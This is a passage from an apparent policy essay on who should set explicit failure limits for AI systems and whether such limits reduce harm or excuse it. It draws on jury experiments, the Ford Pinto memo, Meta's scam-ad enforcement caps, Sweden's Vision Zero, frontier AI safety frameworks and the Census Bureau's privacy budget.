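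Numerical limits make no sense for deliberate wrongs. If a landlord tells a model to reject Muslims, it would be absurd to allow this for 1 application in 1,000, and hardly anyone who defends such limits would propose it. The same applies to AI systems that the law bans. An inspector might still count these cases to decide where to investigate, without treating any of them as permissible.

Some harms fall between these categories. A chatbot developer may absolutely forbid sexual content involving minors but be unable to guarantee that its model will never produce any. If the prohibition covered every risk of such output, nobody could run a chatbot, and absolute rights raise the same problem. The developer can coherently hold that no instance is acceptable, investigate each one it finds, and set a failure rate at which it will withdraw the model. Its choice of rate would reflect how much confidence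 it needs in its safeguards, without permitting anyone to produce the content.

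## Do explicit limits reduce harm or excuse it?

An explicit limit could force an operator to count its failures and act when there are too many, but it could also excuse the operator from fixing any failures below the limit. There is some evidence for both effects. Meta delivered its housing ads much more evenly after a court order required it to, though the order had loopholes. British police chiefs, who had set no limit, abandoned a less biased setting within a month. Experiments also suggest that operators may avoid stating limits at all, because people punish organisations for weighing harm against money.

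### Punishing the calculation

*Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) summarises two experiments from around the year 2000 with almost 700 people eligible for jury service. Participants read about a carmaker that had decided against a safer electrical system. The change would have cost $40 million, or $400 per vehicle, and prevented ten deaths, at a cost of $4 million per life saved. Courts had already awarded $800,000 in compensation. Participants decided whether the company should also pay punitive damages, meant to punish and deter, and if so, how much. Different groups read different accounts of how the company had made its decision.

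| What the company did | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No analysis of costs and benefits | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing each life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing each life at $3 million | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by an engineer, which the company did not use | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of how similar studies had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

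The company that valued each life at $3 million used the US road safety regulator's figure, and by that standard the change was not worth its cost. Its penalty was still ten times that of the company that did no analysis. Viscusi suspects that jurors treated the $3 million as a starting point that their award had to exceed. If so, part of the increase came from seeing a large number rather than from greater disapproval. The analyses affected how much people wanted the company to pay much more than whether they wanted to punish it.

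MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, a reply to Viscusi, accepted the results for the sake of argument but doubted that they simply showed bias. Viscusi had blamed hindsight, but respondents knew about the deaths whichever account they read. MacCoun thought the results might instead reflect a conflict between risk analysis and ordinary ideas of blame. That seems plausible, since many people think it is worse to leave a danger in place knowingly. The company that did no analysis "did not believe" the risk was significant, whereas a company that had done one knew how many deaths to expect. The respondents also answered individually, without the arguments and deliberation of a real trial.

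In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator who could either pay for a child's liver transplant or spend the $1 million on other hospital needs. Participants thought worse of him if he deliberated for a long time, even if he chose to save the child. When the choice was between two sick children, they thought better of him for deliberating. Tetlock calls the first kind of choice a "taboo trade-off", because it sets a sacred value against money, and the second a "tragic" one, because it sets two sacred values against each other.

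This might explain why the last company in Viscusi's table did relatively well. The company explained that it had chosen other design changes that might save more lives at less cost, so it was weighing lives against other lives rather than against money. A benefits office could defend its limit on wrongful suspensions in the same way, by showing how the money would help other claimants, but only if they actually received it.

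### The Ford Pinto memorandum

The most famous calculation of this kind is in a Ford memorandum that many people misremember. In the popular version, Ford calculated that paying for deaths in its Pinto cars would be cheaper than fitting an $11 part to stop the fuel tank catching fire in rear-end crashes. Even MacCoun describes the memo as the basis for rejecting an $11 change to each Pinto.

Ford actually wrote the memo in 1973, when the Pinto had already been in production for about three years, to oppose a proposed federal safety rule. It concerned fires after vehicles roll over, and it covered 12.5 million cars and light trucks. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) reproduces the figures:

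- Benefits: 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700, or about $49.5 million.
- Costs: $11 for each of 12.5 million vehicles, or about $137 million.

According to WardsAuto, the law professor Gary Schwartz found that the memo was about American vehicles in general, was meant only for regulators and did not discuss the cost of lawsuits. Schwartz also found that Ford put a value on life because the regulators did. Viscusi instead traces that value, $200,000, to typical court awards and criticises it as far too low. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), which made the case famous, put burn deaths from Pinto crashes at 500 "by conservative estimates". Federal investigators later counted 27 deaths up to mid-1977 in rear-end Pinto crashes with fires.

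None of this clears Ford. The California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981) describes crash tests in which the Pinto's tank failed at about 21 miles per hour, and a different Ford report, from April 1971, that recommended postponing fuel-tank protection from 1974 to 1976 to save $20.9 million. The protection would have cost $4 to $8 per car. The court held that a jury could reasonably infer that managers had put off the repair to increase profits. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to a boy who suffered severe burns, and the trial judge cut the award to $3.5 million.

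Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, argue that Ford never decided to sell an unsafe car, and that the Pinto resulted from separate parts of the organisation routinely doing their jobs. If they are right, the case supports explicit limits more than it discredits them. A stated crash speed up to which the fuel tank must not leak, with a named manager responsible for it, would have forced someone to decide whether to sell the car.

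### The incentive to write nothing down

Viscusi thinks car companies learned from such cases to stop analysing safety on paper. In 2014 General Motors (GM) recalled millions of cars, many of them for a faulty ignition switch that it linked to 13 deaths. The company had told staff to avoid words such as "defect", and GM's 315-page investigation report mentioned no study that weighed the cost of a repair against the danger. Viscusi acknowledges that nobody knows whether fear of lawsuits caused this culture.

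GM's silence did not make its customers safer. The US government valued preventing a death at $9.1 million, so preventing 13 deaths was worth about $118 million, more than the estimated $100 million cost of a recall. By January 2015 the administrator of GM's compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims, which raises the benefit to $455 million. This calculation relies on hindsight, but it shows that putting a price on lives can favour the safer choice if the price is high enough.

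*Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) proposes giving companies legal protection for responsible risk analyses, but a company could use that protection to excuse the harm as well. Viscusi's earlier paper, *Corporate risk analysis*, suggests a better rule, under which liability depends on the safety decision and not on whether the company analysed it. A lawyer then couldn't treat the existence of a failure budget as proof of recklessness, but the operator would still be liable for setting it too high.

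AI developers have a similar incentive to avoid publishing explicit limits. If a chatbot developer announced that it would tolerate 50 harassing replies per 100,000, journalists and lawyers would quote the figure after every bad reply. A "safety bar" with no number gives them less to quote. This could help explain why developers publish rates without limits, though there is no direct evidence of their reasons.

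### Meta's limit on the cost of protection

Meta wrote down limits for its work against scam advertising but did not publish them. Jeff Horwitz revealed them in a November 2025 Reuters report based on internal documents, part of the prize-winning work collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods.

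Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance that the advertiser was committing fraud. That threshold makes sense if banning an honest business is 19 times as bad as leaving a fraudster in place (95% divided by 5%). A high threshold is easier to defend when a mistake would cost someone their livelihood, but Meta also had milder options, such as holding an ad until someone had checked the advertiser. Instead, it charged suspected fraudsters below the threshold more for their ads. Meta said the higher prices were meant to make these advertisers less competitive, and that both scam reports and ad revenue fell in tests. Even so, an advertiser with a 90% estimated chance of being a fraudster could keep reaching users, and Meta kept earning money from its ads.

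In the first half of 2025, the enforcement team was also not allowed to take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of total revenue, about $135 million. Losses from honest ads blocked by mistake counted towards this cap. According to another document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with "higher legal risk", so the cap was less than 4% of the income from those ads alone.

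Meta's budget capped the revenue its team could give up to protect users from scams, but it set no limit on the harm to those users. An operator that exceeds a failure budget has to do more to protect people, whereas Meta's team would have had to do less if it had reached its revenue cap, however many scams remained.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He said the documents gave a selective view and that the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Meta did not provide a corrected estimate, so outsiders can't tell how much lower the true figure was.

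Meta also had targets for the harm itself, or something close to it. It planned to cut the share of revenue from ads for scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% in 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. These targets get stricter, but because they are percentages, the amount each one allows rises with total revenue. If total revenue grew by 20% a year, Meta could meet the 2027 target and still earn almost $16 billion from such ads. The reports describe no automatic consequence for missing a target.

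Meta's goal for handling users' complaints was even weaker. In 2023, its safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of about 100,000 valid reports of scam messages each week. They hoped to reduce this to no more than 75%. Meeting that goal would have helped 21,000 more people a week, but Meta could have met it while still mishandling 75,000 valid reports a week.

Meta's advertising from China shows what stronger enforcement could do. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a special team had cut the share of Chinese ad revenue that came from scams and other banned content from 19% to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to 16%. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. The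 documents can't prove that disbanding the team caused the rise, because Meta also relaxed other restrictions. But 19% was clearly not the lowest share Meta could achieve.

### Zero as a goal

One way to avoid excusing harm below a limit is to set the limit at zero. In 1997 Sweden's parliament adopted Vision Zero, the long-term goal that nobody should die or suffer serious injury on the roads. The policy assumes people will make mistakes, so it makes road builders and carmakers share responsibility for keeping those mistakes from being fatal. Sweden built barriers between opposing lanes, lowered some speed limits and installed speed cameras.

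Sweden's road deaths fell from 541 in 1997 to 266 in 2010, and stayed between about 200 and 230 a year from 2020 to 2024. But they had already fallen by more than half between 1970 and 1997. Great Britain, which had targets for reducing casualties but no national goal of zero, cut its deaths by 49% between 1997 and 2010, from 3,599 to 1,850, compared with Sweden's 51%. Cars became safer in both countries, and the recession after 2008 reduced traffic. The evidence for particular measures, especially the barriers, is much stronger than the evidence for the goal of zero, and nobody can observe how many barriers Sweden would have built without that goal.

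Sweden combined its goal of zero road deaths with interim limits. It aimed for at most 270 deaths in 2007 but recorded 471. It then aimed for at most 220 in 2020 and recorded 204, helped by lower traffic during the pandemic. So a government can set a limit on deaths for a given year without calling those deaths acceptable.

AI developers take a similar position on child sexual abuse material. The law bans it, and no developer declares an acceptable rate, although no filter catches everything. OpenAI's researchers still found apparent violations in GPT-5.4's replies. The company prohibits the material but, unlike Sweden, did not publish a series of falling limits.

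Zero tolerance also doesn't specify how hard an operator must look for violations. US law requires online platforms to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they find, but does not require them to search for it. An operator that searches less will find fewer cases and appear closer to zero. Operators therefore need a separate limit on the share of cases their detection systems miss, which they can estimate with hidden tests. For less serious harms, zero can be the wrong aim. For example, a fraud screen can guarantee no false accusations only if it never accuses anyone, which would make it useless for detecting fraud.

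### Designing limits that don't become excuses

A hair-product ad on Meta's platforms reached a more even audience when it ran as a housing ad, which was subject to legal limits, than when it ran as a job or credit ad, which was not. This is the best evidence that a limit can change an AI system's behaviour. The test was small, but it isolates the effect of the ad's category better than a comparison over time would. It supports placing the limit on the harm itself and attaching a consequence that the operator can't waive.

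Limits that tighten over time give an operator a reason to keep improving after it meets the first one. The Swedish targets and the housing-ad limits both tightened, and results improved in both cases, though neither had a comparison group. Meta's scam targets also tightened, but tightening is not enough if the operator can miss a target without consequence or meet it through growth.

Reviewing every severe case prevents a serious fault from being overlooked because the total is low. Sweden's road authority investigates each fatal crash, even when deaths are below the year's target, and asks what change to the road, vehicle or speed could have prevented it. A chatbot developer could do the same whenever a user dies after an unsafe conversation.

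The argument for redress below the limit is mostly about incentives. If the benefits office must compensate each person it wrongly suspends, then after 40 cases against a limit of 98, it still saves money by preventing the 41st. But if compensation is cheap, a company can treat it as a running cost. Viscusi notes that court awards mainly replace lost income, and that economists value preventing a death at about ten times a worker's lost earnings. Similarly, paying wrongly suspended claimants only what they lost could give the office too little incentive to fix its software.

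No published study appears to have compared similar AI systems with and without a failure budget. A benefits agency with 20 offices could make this comparison by introducing a limit in ten randomly chosen offices and having the same independent reviewers count wrongful suspensions in all 20. The offices that start well below the limit would be the most informative, because if their failures rose towards it, the limit would be working as an excuse.

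## Who should set the number?

A public body should set the maximum failure rate, because the companies that build and use AI systems usually benefit from a higher one. But regulators know less about these systems than the companies do, and few people have asked those exposed to the failures how many they would accept. For now, most developers decide for themselves without stating a limit. EU law leaves much of the decision to providers and standards bodies, which have no agreed method for making it.

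### Comparing the candidates

| Candidate | Knowledge | Conflict of interest | Accountability | Power to enforce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers | Know the model best, but not every place it is used | Strong, because a strict limit can delay a release | Mainly to owners and customers | Can change or withdraw the model |
| Organisations that deploy systems | Know the people affected and what a mistake does to them | Often strong, because a strict limit reduces savings or leads | Public agencies answer to politicians, companies to owners | Can switch the system off |
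| Regulators | Depend on companies for data, but can compare many of them | Weaker, though industry and ministers may press them | To the legislature and the courts | Can fine or ban, if the law allows |
| Standards bodies | Strong on engineering, weaker on rights | Company staff do much of the drafting | Weak | None, unless a law relies on their standards |
| Courts | Know the evidence in one case, usually after the harm | Little | Give public reasons that a higher court can review | Can issue binding orders |
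| People exposed | Know what a failure is like, but rarely how often it happens | May overlook what others gain from the system | To nobody | Can only complain, sue or vote |

The organisations that deploy a system often understand its failures best. A benefits office can find out which claimants face eviction if their payments stop, while the software's supplier probably can't. British police chiefs also knew their work well, but they abandoned a less biased setting within a month because it produced fewer leads.

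Courts are better at enforcing a limit than at choosing one, because they are independent and their decisions are binding, but they have little say over which questions reach them. Meta and the Justice Department negotiated the percentages in their settlement, and the court adopted them. In the challenge to the Metropolitan Police's cameras, the judges did not decide whether the false alert rate was acceptable, because nobody had asked them to.

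### What developers have committed to

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the risk-management organisation SaferAI scored each of the 12 policies that companies had published. They rated each policy from 0% to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, giving 0% if it didn't mention the criterion, 50% if it covered it moderately well and 100% if the coverage was exemplary. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

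Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Scores were even lower for defining a risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and the other nine scored below 10%.

These policies cover severe risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI much more than bias, so the scores don't show how the companies handle discrimination. But developers have made their most formal promises about severe risks, and even there the limits are mostly missing.

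OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. But Stelling and colleagues point out that OpenAI doesn't make clear how likely such a harm would have to be before it became unacceptable. A yearly chance of 1 in 10 and a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million would both fit the definition. If the event killed 1,000 people, the first would mean 100 expected deaths a year, and the second would mean one death every 10,000 years on average. None of the 12 companies they assessed combined severity and probability into a limit or described a process for choosing one. Nearly all scored 0% on seeking outside guidance or public input about how much risk to accept.

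Competition can also loosen a limit. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both had clauses that let the companies judge their safeguards partly by what rivals were doing. Anthropic's May 2025 policy said that if another developer had equally dangerous models without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". The company replaced that policy in February 2026, after the assessment. If every developer has such a clause, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them. xAI's draft policy had specific capability thresholds, and its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final policy, released the next month, omitted the thresholds. The timing doesn't prove that the model's results were the reason, but xAI would have found it harder to drop a limit set by an independent body.

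The assessment has weaknesses. It scored documents rather than conduct, so a company with strict but secret limits would score badly. SaferAI also took the criteria from its own earlier proposal and had helped write the policy of G42, which came third. But these problems don't affect the main finding about tolerances, because anyone can check whether a policy contains a maximum probability of harm.

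Law may not fix this if it only holds companies to their own promises, because a company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less or by keeping its promises vague. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

Voluntary US government guidance also leaves the choice to each organisation. In its AI Risk Management Framework, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that companies define "risk tolerances". Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that NIST gives little guidance on how to define or use them.

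### The case for regulators

Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable, because much of the harm falls on people outside the company. A developer that sets its own limit weighs its profits against other people's losses. It can also wait for the results and then argue that they are acceptable, which it couldn't do if someone else had fixed the limit in advance.

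Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, draw the same conclusion from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration, not the aircraft makers, decided that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Campos and colleagues want regulators to set tolerances for AI through democratically legitimate processes. Until that happens, they say, developers should publish their own tolerances, consult the public, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. This would give critics a specific figure to challenge, but developers would still have a conflict of interest.

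Regulators' main weakness is that they know less than companies do about what the models can do and how people use them. A company facing a strict limit also has a reason to underestimate its own risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require companies to use outside assessors who each estimate only one step on the way to a disaster, so that none of them can easily adjust the final figure. Because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable, the researchers think that risk thresholds should for now inform, but not settle, decisions about releasing a model.

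That caution applies mainly to rare catastrophes. A benefits office can count its wrongful suspensions, so a regulator could enforce a strict limit on them now. For discrimination, the obstacle is agreeing on what to count. Koessler and colleagues accept that regulators and companies would first have to develop suitable measures.

Expertise alone doesn't produce a single right answer. According to Koessler and colleagues, most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and few have systematically compared costs and benefits. The acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. So the best argument for letting regulators set the limit is that they have less to gain from a loose one and the public can hold them to account, not that they can calculate the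 correct number.

### A proposed limit on discrimination

Most proposals of this kind leave out bias. An exception is *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a University of California, Berkeley report by Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025). They argue that industry can't set tolerances alone because the same failure does more damage in some places than in others. A rich country can afford to repair infrastructure that a poor one can't, and unequal treatment may cause much deeper resentment in a group that has long suffered it.

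A model meets their threshold for discrimination when its bias scores "exceed acceptable industry standards for fairness metrics" and lead to a substantial disparity in outcomes. This undermines their argument because it lets industry decide what is acceptable after all. If every lender's model were equally biased, none would exceed the industry standard.

The report also recommends regular audits that compare outcomes between groups, and suggests that a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 typically indicates little disparity. The lower figure matches the American four-fifths rule, but the result can depend on which group's rate is divided by the other's. If a lender approves 50% of women and 41% of men, dividing the men's rate by the women's gives 0.82, which passes, while dividing the women's by the men's gives 1.22, which fails. A regulator would have to specify which group's rate goes on top, or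 raise the upper limit to 1.25, which is 1 divided by 0.8. The report improves on the four-fifths rule by treating the ratio as meaningful only if auditors also check combinations of characteristics, such as race and sex together.

Raman and colleagues also make a more useful suggestion about uncertainty. They would let regulators forbid AI in sensitive uses such as lending and healthcare when estimates of the risk are too uncertain, even if nobody has shown that the risk is too high. Companies would then have a reason to collect the missing data, whereas a developer that sets its own limit may prefer not to collect it.

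Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked experts whether each of 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk, including harmful bias and discrimination. One measure was a set of "red lines" that a standards organisation or regulator would define, with an immediate halt if a model crossed them. Depending on the kind of risk, 51–78% agreed that this would be effective. Raman and colleagues cite the survey to show that experts support outside limits. They write that 51–78% agreed that third parties need to set such thresholds, but the survey didn't ask whether third parties need to do so.

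In Uuk and colleagues' survey, experts had to assume that the law required the measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. Uuk and colleagues warn that an expert's agreement doesn't mean the expert wants the measure adopted. They also didn't ask whether limits set by a third party would work better than limits set by the companies. Only 76 of the 303 experts they approached completed the survey, and people from industry, who might have been more sceptical, made up 17% of those invited but 8% of those who answered. The survey is modest evidence that outside limits could work under good conditions, but it provides no evidence about who should set them.

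### How the AI Act passes the question on

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires that the remaining risk of a high-risk system be judged acceptable, but the Act doesn't define an acceptable level. It relies on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Following these standards is voluntary, but once the EU has formally published a reference to one, providers who follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A technical committee's definition of acceptable risk could therefore have nearly the force of law. The Commission wanted the AI standards by April 2025, but they were late, which was one reason lawmakers postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

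Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that these decisions are political and need democratic legitimacy. When a European government restricts a fundamental right, it normally needs a legal basis and a legitimate aim. It must also show that the restriction is proportionate and that no less intrusive option would work. Legislatures and the highest courts usually make those judgements. In practice, the AI Act leaves many of them to private actors, and most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance.

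A fairness measure that requires equal selection rates in hiring favours a different idea of justice from one that requires equal error rates. Orwat and colleagues worry that putting a number in a standard makes the choice between them look like neutral science, and that people may come to understand fairness as whatever the standard measures. The right choice also varies by setting, which a committee writing one standard for every sector can't easily allow for. For example, doctors usually worry more about missing a disease, and criminal courts more about convicting the innocent.

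A parliament can't vote on the error rate of every fraud screen, so it has to delegate some of these choices, as Congress did with aircraft safety. But the public has little control over standards bodies. A regulator answers to ministers and courts, and people can object to its draft rules, whereas a benefits claimant would struggle even to find out which committee is writing the relevant standard.

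The committees may not want the task either. In *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems*, a post on an EU-funded standards forum about the planned European standard on AI risk management, Prinzie writes that there are many methods for defining acceptable risks to health and safety, but that methods for fundamental rights are lacking. For example, software might wrongly refuse a student a place on an education programme. Benefits to other people typically can't make up for violating that student's right to education, so an ordinary weighing of risks and benefits doesn't work. Prinzie asked readers to suggest methods. The only reply, several months later, recommended involving different disciplines and the people affected, but gave no method for reaching a number.

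This is one person's account, but it fits the argument that what is missing is a political choice. A likely solution is for the standard to require a process and let each company set the level. The international standard on risk management for medical devices already requires manufacturers to have criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't set the levels. If the AI standard does the same, lawmakers will have passed the decision to a committee, and the committee will have passed it back to the companies, which have a conflict of interest.

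### A public body that published its number

The US Census Bureau has already set an explicit budget for an ethical harm, the loss of privacy. The law requires it to keep people's answers confidential, but someone with enough computing power can sometimes work out individual answers from published tables. For the 2020 census, the bureau added random noise to most of its counts and limited the possible loss of privacy with a quantity called epsilon (ε). In the simplest version of the method, the rule is:

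P(a given result with one person's true answer) ≤ e^ε × P(the same result with a different answer)

With a small ε, the published tables would look much the same whatever any one person had answered, so they reveal little about that person. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that a neighbour gave a particular answer. With ε = 1, the neighbour's own record can raise that estimate to at most 2.7%. With ε = 4.5, it can raise it to at most 48%. These are worst cases, and the real risk is usually much lower. A small ε also requires more noise, which makes the counts less accurate, especially for small places and small groups.

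The bureau consulted users by running 2010 census data through the new system so that they could compare the results with the published counts. Its test releases in 2020 used a total ε of 4.5. Many users complained about errors, and the bureau raised the figure to 12.2 in a release in April 2021. That June, a committee of senior bureau officials settled on 19.61 for the data that states use to draw electoral districts, although Congress had never voted on a value.

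Critics attacked the decision from both sides. Steven Ruggles, a historical demographer, argued that the bureau had exaggerated the danger to privacy and would damage research. A Harvard team that included the political scientist Kosuke Imai found that the noise in the April release distorted counts in racially mixed areas. Alabama sued to stop the method and lost. Privacy advocates objected that a guarantee with ε = 19.61 rules out almost nothing in the worst case. In the example of the neighbour, the estimate could rise from 1% to near certainty.

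Unlike AI developers, the bureau named a number, let outsiders test the consequences, and decided before it published the real data. But states and researchers could measure the errors in the test data and had staff to complain about them, while people whose answers might leak had no comparable way to take part. The bureau more than quadrupled the limit. A regulator consulting on a fraud screen could expect the same imbalance, with agencies presenting detailed figures on lost savings and few claimants taking part.

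### Asking the people exposed

Researchers have occasionally asked people what error rates they would accept, as in the Copenhagen hospital poll and the German survey on algorithms, but neither result was binding on any operator. Polls like these also give people little chance to weigh the downsides of a strict limit.

A citizens' jury, in which a small group hears evidence and deliberates for several days, gives people more information on which to base their answers. In 2019, two British juries with 36 members in total considered whether AI systems should have to explain their decisions if doing so made the systems less accurate. The jurors preferred accuracy in medical cases such as diagnosing strokes, but gave explanations more weight in recruitment and criminal justice. The jurors didn't set a failure rate, but they showed that members of the public can weigh such trade-offs and will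 answer differently for different uses.

A jury could choose a limit for the benefits office by comparing versions of its fraud screen. The first row below is the screen from the earlier example, and the other two are invented.

| Version | Wrongful suspensions a year | Improper claims missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current screen | 98 | 698 |
| Stricter | 30 | 1,000 |
| Strictest | 5 | 1,600 |

Moving from the current screen to the middle version spares 68 people a wrongful suspension but misses 302 more improper claims, or about 4 for each person spared. Moving from the middle version to the strictest misses another 24 improper claims for each additional person spared. The office considers a wrongful suspension nine times as bad as a missed improper claim, so it should choose the middle version. If a jury preferred the strictest version, that would imply it considered the office's nine-to-one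 weighting too low.

Who sits on the jury matters as much as the question it is asked. If a minority makes up 10% of the population, a randomly chosen jury of 20 will include two of its members on average, and has a 12% chance of including none. The other 18 jurors might accept a screening system whose mistakes fall mostly on the minority. Organisers could reserve places for the groups most at risk, or require a separate limit for each group that the jury can't waive.

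### Dividing the task

The candidates in the first table have different strengths, so no single one should do the whole job. A regulator could set a ceiling for each type of use, after hearing from a jury that included people at risk. For benefits screening, the ceiling might be 1 wrongful suspension per 1,000 proper claims in every ethnic group. Because each office knows its own software and claimants, it would then have to reduce failures further unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit, as under ALARP. Independent reviewers would count the failures, much as monitoring boards do in medicine, and courts could enforce both the ceiling and the duty to improve on it.

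British safety regulation already works roughly like this, and its ceilings on the risk of death rarely matter in practice because the duty to improve usually requires operators to reduce the risk further. A regulator with limited knowledge can therefore set an imperfect ceiling without ruining the system. But the duty to improve depends on inspectors who can tell whether an operator has overlooked a better option. New York City's law on hiring software shows how little a rule achieves when the responsible department seldom checks compliance. Without skilled inspectors, operators would probably treat the ceiling as the only rule.

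Regulators can also move too slowly for software that changes every few months. They could reduce this problem by setting limits on harms to people rather than on the technical features of models. A ceiling on wrongful suspensions still makes sense when the office replaces its software. If each limit expired after perhaps two or three years, the regulator would have to look again at what the best systems can do.

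Political control is a more serious objection, because a government that can set a limit can also remove it. The American retreat from disparate impact shows the danger, though employees can still sue because Congress wrote the principle into employment law. This suggests that a statute should require a ceiling and protection for each group, and let the regulator update the figure. A determined legislature could still remove those requirements, but it would have to do so openly.

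Orwat and colleagues argue that if the state accepts that some percentage of people will suffer violations of their rights, it treats those people as having less than equal moral worth. Better institutions can't fully solve this problem. A public ceiling makes it worse in one respect, because an official number has an authority that a company's own number lacks. An office that had wrongly suspended 60 people could tell them that the regulator had approved up to 98. The law that creates the ceiling should therefore state that compliance is no defence against a claim from someone the system has wronged.
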